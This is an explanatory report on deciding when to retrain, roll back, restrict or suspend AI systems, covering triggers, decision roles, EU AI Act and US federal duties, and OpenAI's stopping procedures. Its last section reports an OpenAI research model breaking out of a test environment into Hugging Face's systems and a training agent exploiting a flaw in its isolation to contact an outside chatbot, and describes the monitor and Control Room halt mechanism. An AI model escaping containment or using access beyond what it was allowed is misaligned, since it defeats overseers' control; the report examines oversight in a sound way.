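Restricting use can be better than either continuing or suspending when the errors are concentrated in cases that the operator can recognise beforehand. Suppose 3,000 of the 30,000 claims are for floods, and the system gets 44% of these wrong and 4% of the others. The overall error rate is still 8%. If staff take over the flood claims, each costs $10 ($4 in wages and $6 in errors), or $30,000 in total. The other 27,000 claims cost $4 each in errors, or $108,000. The combined cost of $138,000 is less than that of any response in the first table.

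If the errors were spread evenly, the same restriction would make things slightly worse, because it would replace an error cost of $8 per claim with a cost of $10 per claim. At these prices, staff should take over any group of claims in which the system's error rate is above 10%. The restriction lowers the risk of an accident only if the accident would come from the restricted group.

*An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a protocol for a study in Oman, includes such a restriction. The tool predicts whether children with diabetes will keep using their glucose monitors. Every six months, a committee will compare its performance by sex, age, region and type of insulin treatment. If the committee finds a "meaningful subgroup disparity", the researchers will pause the tool's outputs for that group alone and recalibrate the model, so other children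 can still benefit from the tool. Defining "meaningful" with a number would leave less room for argument. A fault that appears just after a review could also last almost six months.

### Retrain, alert or roll back

A cost comparison by hand is practical for one large decision, but a model that handles thousands of cases a day may need a decision every week. Most automatic methods choose only between retraining and doing nothing. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, propose a framework that can also alert a person or return to the previous model. It retrains only when three conditions, called gates, hold at once:

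1. A drift detector has signalled a change and estimated when it began.
2. Correct answers have arrived for at least 70% of the training window, which starts at the estimated beginning of the change. By default the window covers 2,700 cases. If answers arrive 800 cases late, the model can retrain about 2,690 cases after the change at the earliest.
3. The model has lost enough accuracy. In symbols, A(before) − A(now) ≥ θ, where θ is a threshold such as 5 percentage points. The "before" period ends 200 cases ahead of the estimated change, because detectors react late and the cases just before a signal may already belong to the new conditions.

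The third gate measures how much accuracy the model has lost, but a new model may not recover all of it. The measurement also doesn't include the cost of retraining.

If the detector signals a change but there are too few answers, or accuracy has barely fallen, the system sends an alert and keeps the old model. It also sends an alert when the detector signals no change but accuracy has slipped or the input data look doubtful. After an alert, it monitors more closely for a while. If the missing answers arrive while the drift signal is still active, it rechecks the conditions for retraining and can retrain the model.

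Every retrained model then goes through a canary release, which sends a small share of real traffic to a new version before everyone gets it. In stage one, the new model handles 20% of cases until the correct answers for 300 of them are in. In stage two, it handles all cases until 600 answers are in, while the old model runs in the background for comparison. The system rolls back to the old model if the new one is less accurate by more than a set margin, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, if the input data look corrupt for some time, or if the correct answers don't arrive before a deadline.

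To replace the old model permanently, the new one must avoid these failures and also do slightly better than the old one on a test. The test counts only cases in which exactly one of the two models was right. If the new model was right in a of them and the old model in b, the new one passes if (a − b)/√(a + b) ≥ 1. With 36 such cases, the new model must be right in at least 21. If it is right in only 19, the old model returns. The test is lenient, since a new model that was no better than the old one would pass about 16% of the time.

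After a rollback, the system enters one of two kinds of hold, depending on the reason:

- Corrupt data lead to a hard hold. The system may not retrain at all until 200 cases in a row look clean or a long waiting time runs out, because a model trained on corrupt data learns the corruption.
- A poor new model leads to a soft hold with a shorter waiting time. The system may retrain early in an emergency, when accuracy has fallen much further than the third gate requires, enough answers are available and the data are clean.

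A single long waiting time for both retraining and rolling back would stop the system from repeatedly switching between them, but it could also leave the system unable to respond when a real change follows soon after a data fault.

One full cycle takes about 6,390 cases with the default settings, so the claims system, which handles 1,000 claims a day, would need more than six days. If conditions change again within that time, the system will still be adapting to the previous change.

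### How the framework did in tests

Sadeghian and colleagues ran the framework on 13 data streams. Eight were public datasets, on subjects such as electricity prices, insects and airline flights. The researchers made the other five by planting changes or corrupted data in real streams. They compared the framework with six policies:

- never respond
- retrain on a fixed schedule
- retrain whenever a detector signals a change
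- send alerts only
- retrain on a signal, with a canary release
- retrain on a signal if the expected gain exceeds the cost

Each correct prediction added one point, and each retraining subtracted a fixed number of points. An alert subtracted 5% of that number, and a rollback subtracted 20%.

The researchers had predicted that the framework would perform best in every setting, but it did not. When a retraining was weighted no more heavily than a single error, one of the two simplest retraining policies (on a schedule or on every signal) had the highest score on every stream. Under that weighting, holding off on retraining saves almost nothing and delays useful updates.

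The framework did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams there was a range of prices at which it beat scheduled retraining, retraining on every signal and doing nothing:

| Stream | Change | Price of one retraining, in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Planted: corrupt data, then a sudden change | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | Natural | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover | Planted: gradual | 162 to 1,984 |
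| Electricity | Planted: sudden | 237 to 961 |

The simple policies work best below the range, because retraining is cheap, and doing nothing works best above it. In the claims example, one retraining costs as much as 400 errors ($40,000 / $100), which lies inside all four ranges. But three of the four changes were introduced deliberately, and the other nine streams had no such range or none that held in every run. When one retraining cost as much as 100 errors, the framework did better than the policy that weighs cost on five streams and worse on eight.

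On the five streams with planted events, the framework retrained before the event between one eighth and one third as often as the policy that followed every signal. Some of those early retrainings may have been justified, because the underlying real data were changing too. When retraining was cheap, the framework still scored lower than that policy on four of the five streams.

Sadeghian and colleagues counted each retraining as one error, then switched off the canary release and changed nothing else. The score rose on 11 of the 13 streams, fell on one and stayed the same on the other. Rollbacks can only happen during a canary release, so this test removed them as well. The canary had rejected many new models that would have been improvements. On the forest data, the framework retrained about 60 times per run with the canary and 99 times without it. The result might reverse if each retraining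 counted as many errors.

Rollbacks also failed in the situation that most motivated them, when corrupted data is subtle enough to escape the data checks. When the researchers planted such data, the framework rolled back in most runs but scored about 8% lower than the policy that retrained on every signal and could not roll back. One reason is that the framework starts retraining as soon as 70% of the answers are in, so its new models learned from fewer cases.

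The evidence on the two kinds of hold is also limited. They made no difference to the score on the stream chosen to test them. The researchers then built another stream in which a real change came shortly after a data fault. In all 30 runs on that stream, a single long hold was still blocking retraining when the change arrived. The two-part design was never blocking it at that point, and its accuracy was 4.5 percentage points higher. This shows that the design can help, but not how often it would, because the researchers built the stream to create this situation.

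These simulations all used models that sort rows of data into categories, so the numbers don't apply to a chatbot. If retraining is automatic and takes few resources, a simple schedule probably works best. If one retraining is as bad for the operator as hundreds of errors, the gates are worth testing on the operator's own past data. The test should include the settings, because 10 of the 21 changes the researchers tried helped on one group of streams and hurt on another.

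### Writing triggers in advance

A trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that requires someone to act when it is met. With triggers in place, operators don't have to agree on what counts as serious during an incident, when the people who built the system or promised its savings have reasons to wait. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, written for the ethics boards that approve research on people, says a monitoring plan should specify the measures, how often someone checks them, who must act, and the thresholds for changing, suspending or ending the use of a system.

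*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), from Google, gives a complete model policy for an invented online game. The target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, which leaves an "error budget" of 0.1%, or 1,000 errors in a million requests. If errors over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team must stop all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service meets its target again. The team must also work on reliability if a bug in the service's own code caused the errors, but it may continue developing new features if the cause was a company-wide network failure. If people disagree about the calculation or the required action, the chief technology officer decides. The policy also sets a date, about a year later, for the team to review it.

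The four-week window moves forward every day. Google Cloud (2018) recommends rolling windows because a budget that resets on the first of the month makes the response depend on the date. An outage could stop releases for four weeks if it happened on the 2nd, but only for a day if it happened on the 30th.

Long windows are slow, however. Suppose the operator of the claims system sets a limit of 5% errors over 30 days, or 1,500 errors, and learns of every error on the same day. At the old rate of 4% the window contains 1,200 errors. When the rate doubles, each day adds 40 more than before, so the total passes 1,500 only on the eighth day. A second trigger at 60 errors in one day would almost certainly go off on the first day, at the price of a false alarm about once in three years. The operator might therefore write:

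| Condition | Required response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,500 errors in the past 30 days | Stop releasing new versions, except security fixes, and look for the cause | The total is back to 1,500 or less |
| More than 60 errors in one day | Roll back the same day, or record the reason for not doing so | A corrected version has passed a canary release |
| One customer receives another's medical file | Suspend at once | Engineers have reproduced and fixed the fault |
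| Staff report a serious problem that fits no other row | Decide within 24 hours and record the reasons | As the decision states |

The medical file needs no threshold because a single case is enough. *Policy Cards* (2025) also distinguishes between measures with thresholds and single events that require action, for an AI agent that sorts patients by urgency. Detectors check for signs such as confidence below 0.8, and a clinical board reviews the system every 14 days. But if the agent issues a diagnosis or prescription on its own, or sorts a patient without vital signs, one such event triggers the plan for withdrawing the change. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly recommends separate thresholds for a warning and a stop, and temporary suspension when safety is at risk.

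A retraining threshold too close to normal variation can do more harm than having none. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining policies in 3,933 simulated runs, each with a limited number of retrainings. One policy retrained whenever the recent error rate passed 27%, slightly above the usual 24%. When retraining was quick, the policy used up its retrainings before the real change came, and its accuracy after a sudden change was 49%. Accuracy was 72% when retraining was slow, because the delay kept the policy from reacting to noise so often. A minimum interval between retrainings would have the same benefit without the delay.

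In Dasari's tests, a fixed schedule beat this error trigger by 9 to 10 percentage points after sudden and gradual changes in artificial data, and beat a statistical drift detector by 9 to 16. The triggers seemed to do better only when the data kept switching back and forth, and that difference could have been chance. When the model also learned a little from every case, the choice of policy hardly mattered. The tests assumed that correct answers arrive immediately, and Dasari expects late answers to make triggers do worse. So a fixed schedule is a good default for routine retraining, while triggers are better kept for harm that needs an immediate response. The interval between scheduled retrainings needs to be longer than the time each one takes. In one setup, retraining took 520 steps but was scheduled every 500, so the system skipped every second retraining.

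The required response should also fit the fault. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, calls for clinically meaningful thresholds and a search for the precise cause before anyone changes the model. Automatic retraining skips this search, which is risky if the cause is a broken data feed.

### When the evidence is thin

Suppose the operator can't observe every error, so it has someone check 200 random claims. The check finds 12 errors, or 6%, which is consistent with a true rate of 4%, the normal level, but also with one of 8%. The operator does nothing if the rule is to keep the system running until someone proves that it has got worse, but must act if the rule is to run it only while someone can prove that it hasn't. The operator should therefore choose the rule in advance.

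We can use the costs to estimate how much proof to ask for, as with a rollback whose cause is uncertain. Over the month, a rollback saves $80,000 if the error rate is 8% and wastes $40,000 if it is still 4%, so it saves money on average if the probability of a decline is above one third. Strong proof of a decline is therefore too much to require before a rollback. Suspension costs more than continuing even if the decline is certain, so proof of a decline would not justify it without the risk of an accident.

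When accidents are rare, an operator usually can't prove from a system's own records that it is safe or that it is dangerous. By the rule of three, an operator would need 107 months without an accident to show that the monthly probability is below 2.8%. Operators who required such proof of safety would suspend almost every new system, while those who waited for proof of danger would keep systems running until the first accident. The operator therefore has to use other evidence, such as near misses and the history of similar systems, and choose a default for cases where that evidence is also inconclusive.

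Sadeghian and colleagues put the burden of proof on the new model, so the old one stays if the answers are late or the difference is small. That is sensible when the old model is known to be safe. But they warn that in areas such as credit or health care, an automatic rollback can silently restore the known faults that retraining was meant to fix.

AI developers have had the same difficulty with risks that haven't yet caused harm. Anthropic (2026) describes it in announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Earlier versions required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities, but the company found these thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that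 the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they end. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, at what it calls reasonable cost, but precaution is much harder to keep up when it means giving up a product.

A deadline can keep a team from waiting indefinitely when it is uncertain. Google Cloud gives the example of a service that fails half of its requests for an hour for no obvious reason. Engineers make finding the cause their priority for a week. If they haven't found it by then, they pause the release of new features until the outage drops out of the 30-day window.

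### The case against fixed triggers

People can avoid a trigger without fixing the underlying problem. For example, a team that must stop releases at 1,500 errors can reclassify some of them as misuse by customers. The more disruptive the required response, the stronger this temptation is. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic once committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports the company's argument that this commitment gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the commitment.

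Williams and Freund have mixed views of the change. They think the commitment gave Anthropic more reason not to release a model without adequate safeguards, since the public would have noticed a broken promise. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because earlier versions let it relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. On balance, they would rather a company be open about its limits than make promises it won't keep. The case is weaker evidence against triggers set by an ordinary operator, for whom a pause means a few days of extra staff costs rather than falling behind competitors.

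Fixed triggers also cover only the failures that someone thought of. A limit on wrongly sorted claims would not detect a system that sorts claims correctly but insults customers. Thresholds may become outdated as the system and its users change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between February and July 2026. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) is a framework based on work with Swedish companies and public agencies. It calls thresholds for moving from one project stage to the next provisional, and gives the most weight to evidence from real use.

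These objections are good reasons to design triggers carefully, but people who decide everything case by case can also find excuses to wait, and leave no record of it. Several precautions help. Someone outside the team can do the counting. Thurgood's policy requires the team to work on reliability if misclassified errors have hidden a missed target. A general trigger, like the last row of the operator's table, covers problems nobody foresaw. A trigger can also require a decision with written reasons instead of one fixed action, which makes it easier to admit that the condition is met. This is too lenient for severe harm, because a manager under pressure could justify keeping the system running, so the leak of a medical file should lead straight to suspension. The operator should change thresholds only on planned dates, and never when one is about to be crossed.

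### When users don't know the system has changed

Changing a system is risky, even when the change is meant as a repair. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes. *PRIME 2.0* recommends repeating every test from before the first release whenever someone modifies a model. Avoiding changes is risky too. Google Cloud has seen developers keep working during a freeze, and the accumulated changes then caused a series of broken releases.

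Tests of the model can also miss problems that an update causes for users. People who work with a system for months learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine this problem in *Update Opacity*. Hatherley had earlier named it update opacity, meaning that users can't tell why the system now gives a different output for the same input. The explanation may not exist, may be in a document that users never see, or may be too technical to help them.

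Their main example is an invented hospital system that recommends whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or keep watching. After eight months, new software on the scanners changes the images, and the developer retrains the model. Its average accuracy improves slightly, but it recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations change for some borderline cases. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps observing a patient who needs a transfer, and the patient gets worse. The developer can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

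Telling users about every update would make the important ones easy to miss, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The developer measures the system's behaviour at launch, m(t₀), and after each update, m(tᵢ), and informs users when the difference exceeds the threshold, Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε. Suppose the shares of the three recommendations shift from 50%, 30% and 20% to 47%, 36% and 17%. The differences add up to 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 percentage points. With a threshold of 10, the hospital would have to tell its doctors, even if the accuracy were the same. Because each version is compared with the launch version, small changes that add up to more than the threshold also have to be reported.

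The rule works only if the measurements include what users rely on, so the developer has to measure small groups, such as elderly patients, separately. Resetting the starting point after users have learned of a change also makes sense, because otherwise every later update will set off another notice. Nobody has yet tested whether such notices help people use a changed system well.

Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short notice on the doctor's screen that names the affected patients and the direction of the change, a summary for the managers who oversee the system, and a full record for auditors. The hospital should also record that the staff concerned received the notice.

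A rollback also needs a notice, because it changes the system's behaviour just as an update does. If claims staff are used to the current version and mishandle one extra claim in a hundred during the first month after the rollback, that adds 300 errors, or $30,000. This raises the cost of the rollback from $160,000 to $190,000, slightly more than the $185,000 estimated for rolling back and then releasing a retrained model. But that option changes the system twice in a month, so its estimate needs the same correction.

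## Who may decide, and what the law requires

A trigger only works if someone on duty has the authority to act on it. At six o'clock on Tuesday, the insurer's head of customer service can see the complaints but may not know whether blocking deadline questions is up to customer service, the technical team or a director who has gone home. If it takes until morning to find out, the chatbot will have answered another thousand questions.

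### A workable division of roles

The insurer could divide the work like this:

| Role | Who holds it | What they may do | What they write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | The complaints supervisor and the technical team | Alert whoever is on duty | What they noticed, and when |
| Stopping | The duty manager, day or night | Block a topic or take the chatbot offline without asking anyone | The time, the step taken and a one-line reason |
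| Restarting | The head of claims and the risk officer together | Switch the chatbot back on once it meets written conditions | The likely cause, the repair, the test results and any remaining doubts |
| Reviewing | An auditor from outside customer service | Examine the stop, the restart and any delay, and propose new triggers | Whether each decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time |

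The duty manager should also record a decision not to stop the chatbot. In a small company, one person may hold several of these roles, but a second person should still approve every restart, because whoever repaired the chatbot is likely to believe the repair worked.

Besides permission, the duty manager needs a tested off switch and somewhere to send customers while the chatbot is offline. It must also be clear that anyone who orders a needless stop in good faith will face no consequences, because a manager who is reprimanded for one false alarm will wait longer the next time.

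The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST, recommends much of this. One of its numbered goals, MANAGE 2.4, is that organisations have mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that don't perform as intended. myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4* reproduces the goal and lists suggested actions, including setting thresholds for a stop, preserving material for investigators, looking for the root cause after every stop and setting criteria for putting the system back into use. Deactivation may be necessary, for example, when risks exceed what the organisation tolerates or when it lacks the capacity to fix the system, as is often the case for operators that bought theirs.

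MANAGE 2.4 also calls for backup arrangements and refers to another goal, GOVERN 1.7, which covers procedures for retiring systems safely. The framework doesn't specify how senior the people who stop or restart a system should be, so each organisation has to decide this.

### Why stopping should need less authority than restarting

Suppose a night without the chatbot costs the insurer €1,000 in overtime, the same as the rollback, and a night of wrong deadlines still costs customers €20,000. The duty manager should then also stop the chatbot once the chance of a fault exceeds 5%, and a cluster of similar complaints may be enough to show that. Whoever restarts it has to be at least 95% sure that the fault is gone, which takes tests, a reading of the logs and probably help from the developer. One person with little information can therefore reasonably order a stop but not a restart.

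Extra approvals also take time, which is scarce before a stop. If a stop needs three managers to agree, and each has an 80% chance of being reachable within the hour, the chance of reaching all three in that time is only 51% (0.8³). Once the chatbot is offline, waiting another day for a signature costs far less than another night of wrong answers. The insurer can also afford some needless stops by the duty manager, since one a month would cost €12,000 a year, less than a single night of wrong deadlines.

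These figures assume a fallback that causes little disruption. If the night staff of an emergency department rely on an AI system to rank patients by urgency, a sudden stop could delay treatment for a critically ill patient. The hospital could let the nurse in charge take any step that has a rehearsed fallback, such as returning to manual ranking for one group of patients, and have a senior doctor on call to decide on other steps. People can also abuse a system that is easy to stop, for instance by filing false complaints to take a company's chatbot offline. The auditor should therefore examine each stop and look for patterns across several.

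### How revenue and launches bias the reading of records

People who depend on a system's revenue can reach a different conclusion from the same records without falsifying anything. Suppose the chatbot's product manager has to pay the €1,000 in overtime from the product budget, but only €2,000 of the €20,000 in harm falls on that budget because customers bear the rest. To this manager, stopping seems worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 50%, instead of 5%. If the chatbot is also due to launch in a second country tomorrow, and a delay would cost the budget another €5,000, the manager would be spending €6,000 to avoid a €2,000 loss even if the fault were certain.

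The bias often affects small, defensible choices. The manager compares the error rate with that of a poor earlier version, blames the complaints on a newspaper article, or asks for one more week of figures. The insurer can limit the bias by fixing the baseline and the triggers in advance, and by giving the power to restart the chatbot to people whose pay doesn't depend on it.

Competition can have a similar effect on a company's written policies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, so that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". A second such model may add less harm once a rival's is available, but the rival's release doesn't make it safer.

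### Duties to act under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will turn some of these decisions into legal duties for high-risk systems. Most insurance chatbots probably fall outside this class. The table summarises the main duties from the European Commission's *Article 20*, *Article 26*, *Article 72* and *Article 73*.

| Article | Who must act | When | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Developer | It has reason to consider that the system breaks the act's rules | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and inform distributors and operators |
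| 26(5) | Operator | It has reason to consider that the system, used as instructed, may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | Suspend use, and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay |
| 72 | Developer | Throughout the system's lifetime | Collect and analyse data on its performance under a written plan |
| 73 | Developer | A serious incident occurs | Report it to the authorities within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases |

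Withdrawing a system means no longer supplying it, while recalling it means getting it back from operators or taking it out of use. As soon as developers learn that a system presents a risk, they must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

The threshold for stopping is low, because "reason to consider" requires less than proof. If an employer's logs suggest that its screening system rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones, the employer would probably have to suspend the system before it knew the cause. Article 26 also requires that the people who oversee a system have the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone who sees a fault but has to wait two days for a director's approval to suspend the system hardly has that authority. The article sets no procedure for resuming use, so operators need their own rules for restarting.

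The monitoring plan that Article 72 requires uses data from operators and, where relevant, covers how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

Article 73 requires a report as soon as the developer establishes that the system caused a serious incident, or that it is reasonably likely to have done so. The latest date depends on the incident:

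- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

The period starts when the developer (or the operator, where applicable) becomes aware of the incident. If unfair rejections come to light after a year, the 15 days begin then, so the deadline doesn't speed up discovery. The developer may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. An operator that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the developer, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the operator can't reach the developer, the reporting rules of Article 73 apply to the operator.

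Article 73 also limits repairs. During its investigation, the developer must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it doesn't need their permission. The rule still allows an emergency stop, because suspending a model doesn't change it, whereas retraining can destroy evidence. The safest order is to suspend the system, copy it and its logs, inform the authorities and only then repair it. The authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

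These reporting rules bind only developers of high-risk systems. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, Article 55 places a similar duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable class. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft for consultation, on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

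Few operators have to follow these rules yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to the lack of finished technical standards. It also lists a later date, 2 August 2030, for systems intended for public authorities.

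Cooley also notes that systems lawfully on the market before the rules apply can stay there without new obligations as long as their design doesn't change significantly. A thorough repair could count as a significant change and trigger the full set of obligations, which gives developers of older systems a reason to prefer small fixes.

### The US federal deadline

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as memorandum M-25-21, gave US federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to bring their "high-impact" AI up to a minimum standard. Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not meet it by then.

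AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Examples include tools that help diagnose patients or decide who receives benefits. The minimum standard requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal and a way to give feedback. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system must review the impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. Intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt.

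An agency could satisfy the rule in five ways:

- **Comply** and document the seven practices.
- **Discontinue** the use.
- **Run it as a pilot** of limited scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer has to certify the pilot, people should be able to opt out where possible, and the seven practices still apply where practicable.
- **Get a waiver** from one or more practices. The chief AI officer must decide this personally and in writing, on the grounds that the practice would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to confirm the waiver every year.
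- **Decide that the use isn't high-impact.** For uses on a list of presumed high-impact purposes, an official has to give the chief AI officer written reasons.

Agencies also have to publish a summary of each waiver and each such decision, with the justification.

In April 2026 the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* combines their answers with their published inventories of AI uses:

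| Agency | Result |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Documented the practices for 90 deployed uses, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
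| Labor | Reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short |
| NASA | Reported proper guardrails for its one high-impact use, but listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not completed |
| State | Retired one pilot, and listed no appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |

The two Energy Department uses were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The department was also one of the few agencies to use a waiver. It waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos, although only high-impact uses need the review and it had classed the tool as not high-impact. Five departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services and Homeland Security, had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop.

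Veterans Affairs is the clearest case of the rule leading to large-scale work. Four of its 94 deployed uses left deployment, and the other 90 have entries in all nine compliance fields of the inventory. But a completed field doesn't show how well a system performs. The department may also have followed many of the practices already, since similar requirements date back to March 2024, under the previous administration.

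### Homeland Security's late update

Homeland Security, with more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, published its update in late July, more than three months after the deadline. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department had filled in most of the missing safeguards. It had also changed the status of several systems:

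- Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was not high-impact. It gave no reason and erased the safeguard entries it had already completed.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool back to the pilot stage, again without a reason, and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". The department had listed the tool as operational since September 2025.
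- ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", in use since February 2019. The tool scored people whose immigration cases were pending from one to five on how likely they were to abscond.
- ICE also retired a tool for screening résumés that it had deployed only in January 2026.

The department did explain why it downgraded a visa database with facial recognition, saying that the tool serves as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision. It raised one system to high-impact, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration, and described the tool's safeguards.

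The Hurricane Score's retirement may have been the rule's most important result, if the rule caused it. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, guessed that the tool simply hadn't helped ICE as intended. The department didn't answer FedScoop's questions, so outsiders can't tell whether monitoring data, the deadline or public criticism led to the decision.

### When a new label is enough

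At least six of the changes at Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency and Homeland Security exempted a system from the full requirements by giving it a new label, with no reported change in what the system did. Some of the new labels may correct an earlier mistake, since a general office assistant such as Copilot is often not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But unless an agency publishes its reasons, readers can't tell from the entry whether it was correcting an error or avoiding the requirements.

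Keeping the high-impact label gave an agency much more work than removing it, and the agency's own officials made that choice. An organisation that sets its own triggers has a similar incentive to reclassify.

A few precautions would make relabelling harder. Someone outside the team that runs the system should approve every downgrade. The old entry should stay visible next to the new one, which would have preserved the safeguards that Customs and Border Protection erased. A pilot should have an end date counted from the system's first use, so that a tool can't become a pilot again after ten months in operation. Stricter wording alone would probably achieve less, because M-25-21 already required published reasons and limited pilots, and Homeland Security still left reasons out. Someone also needs to compare old and new inventories and ask about the differences. So far FedScoop and outside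 experts have done this publicly.

### How OpenAI stops models in training

AI companies have to decide when to stop models in training as well as products that customers use. OpenAI's most detailed account of such decisions concerns training. The company tightened its rules after one of its research models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to the public, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

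For research, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room.
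3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.
4. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software stores earlier permission checks for a short time. OpenAI is working to shorten it.
5. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until it works again.

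The stop happens where the model runs, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function. Refusing all requests after a failure is sensible for research, where a pause mostly delays work. In a hospital, the same design could leave doctors without the system in the middle of a shift.

A fast switch does not shorten the time staff take to decide to use it, as an incident on 20 September shows. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, says that an agent in training found a flaw in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. The alert came well within OpenAI's 30-minute target, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training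 run on hold over cyber risks*. A 35-second switch would have saved only the time staff spent carrying out the stop. To save the time they spent deciding, OpenAI has to let the monitor trigger the stop or let the first person who looks at an alert order it.

Restarting took much longer. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

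### Decisions about released products

Control Room covers research jobs. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate procedures for taking models that the public uses offline. OpenAI also adds filters and investigates suspicious accounts afterwards to protect released models from misuse. It has published much less about who may withdraw a released model, and how fast.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership approved or rejected them, and a committee of the board oversaw the decisions. The people responsible for revenue therefore made the final decision, subject to the board's oversight. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The November account keeps a role for both the advisory group and the board committee.

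Commercial pressure could also weaken the monitoring itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is absorbing the cost of this monitoring while it prepares to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but expected that how strong it would be and how long it would last would depend partly on market pressure.

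### Outside assessors

A company can also let outsiders examine its records. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

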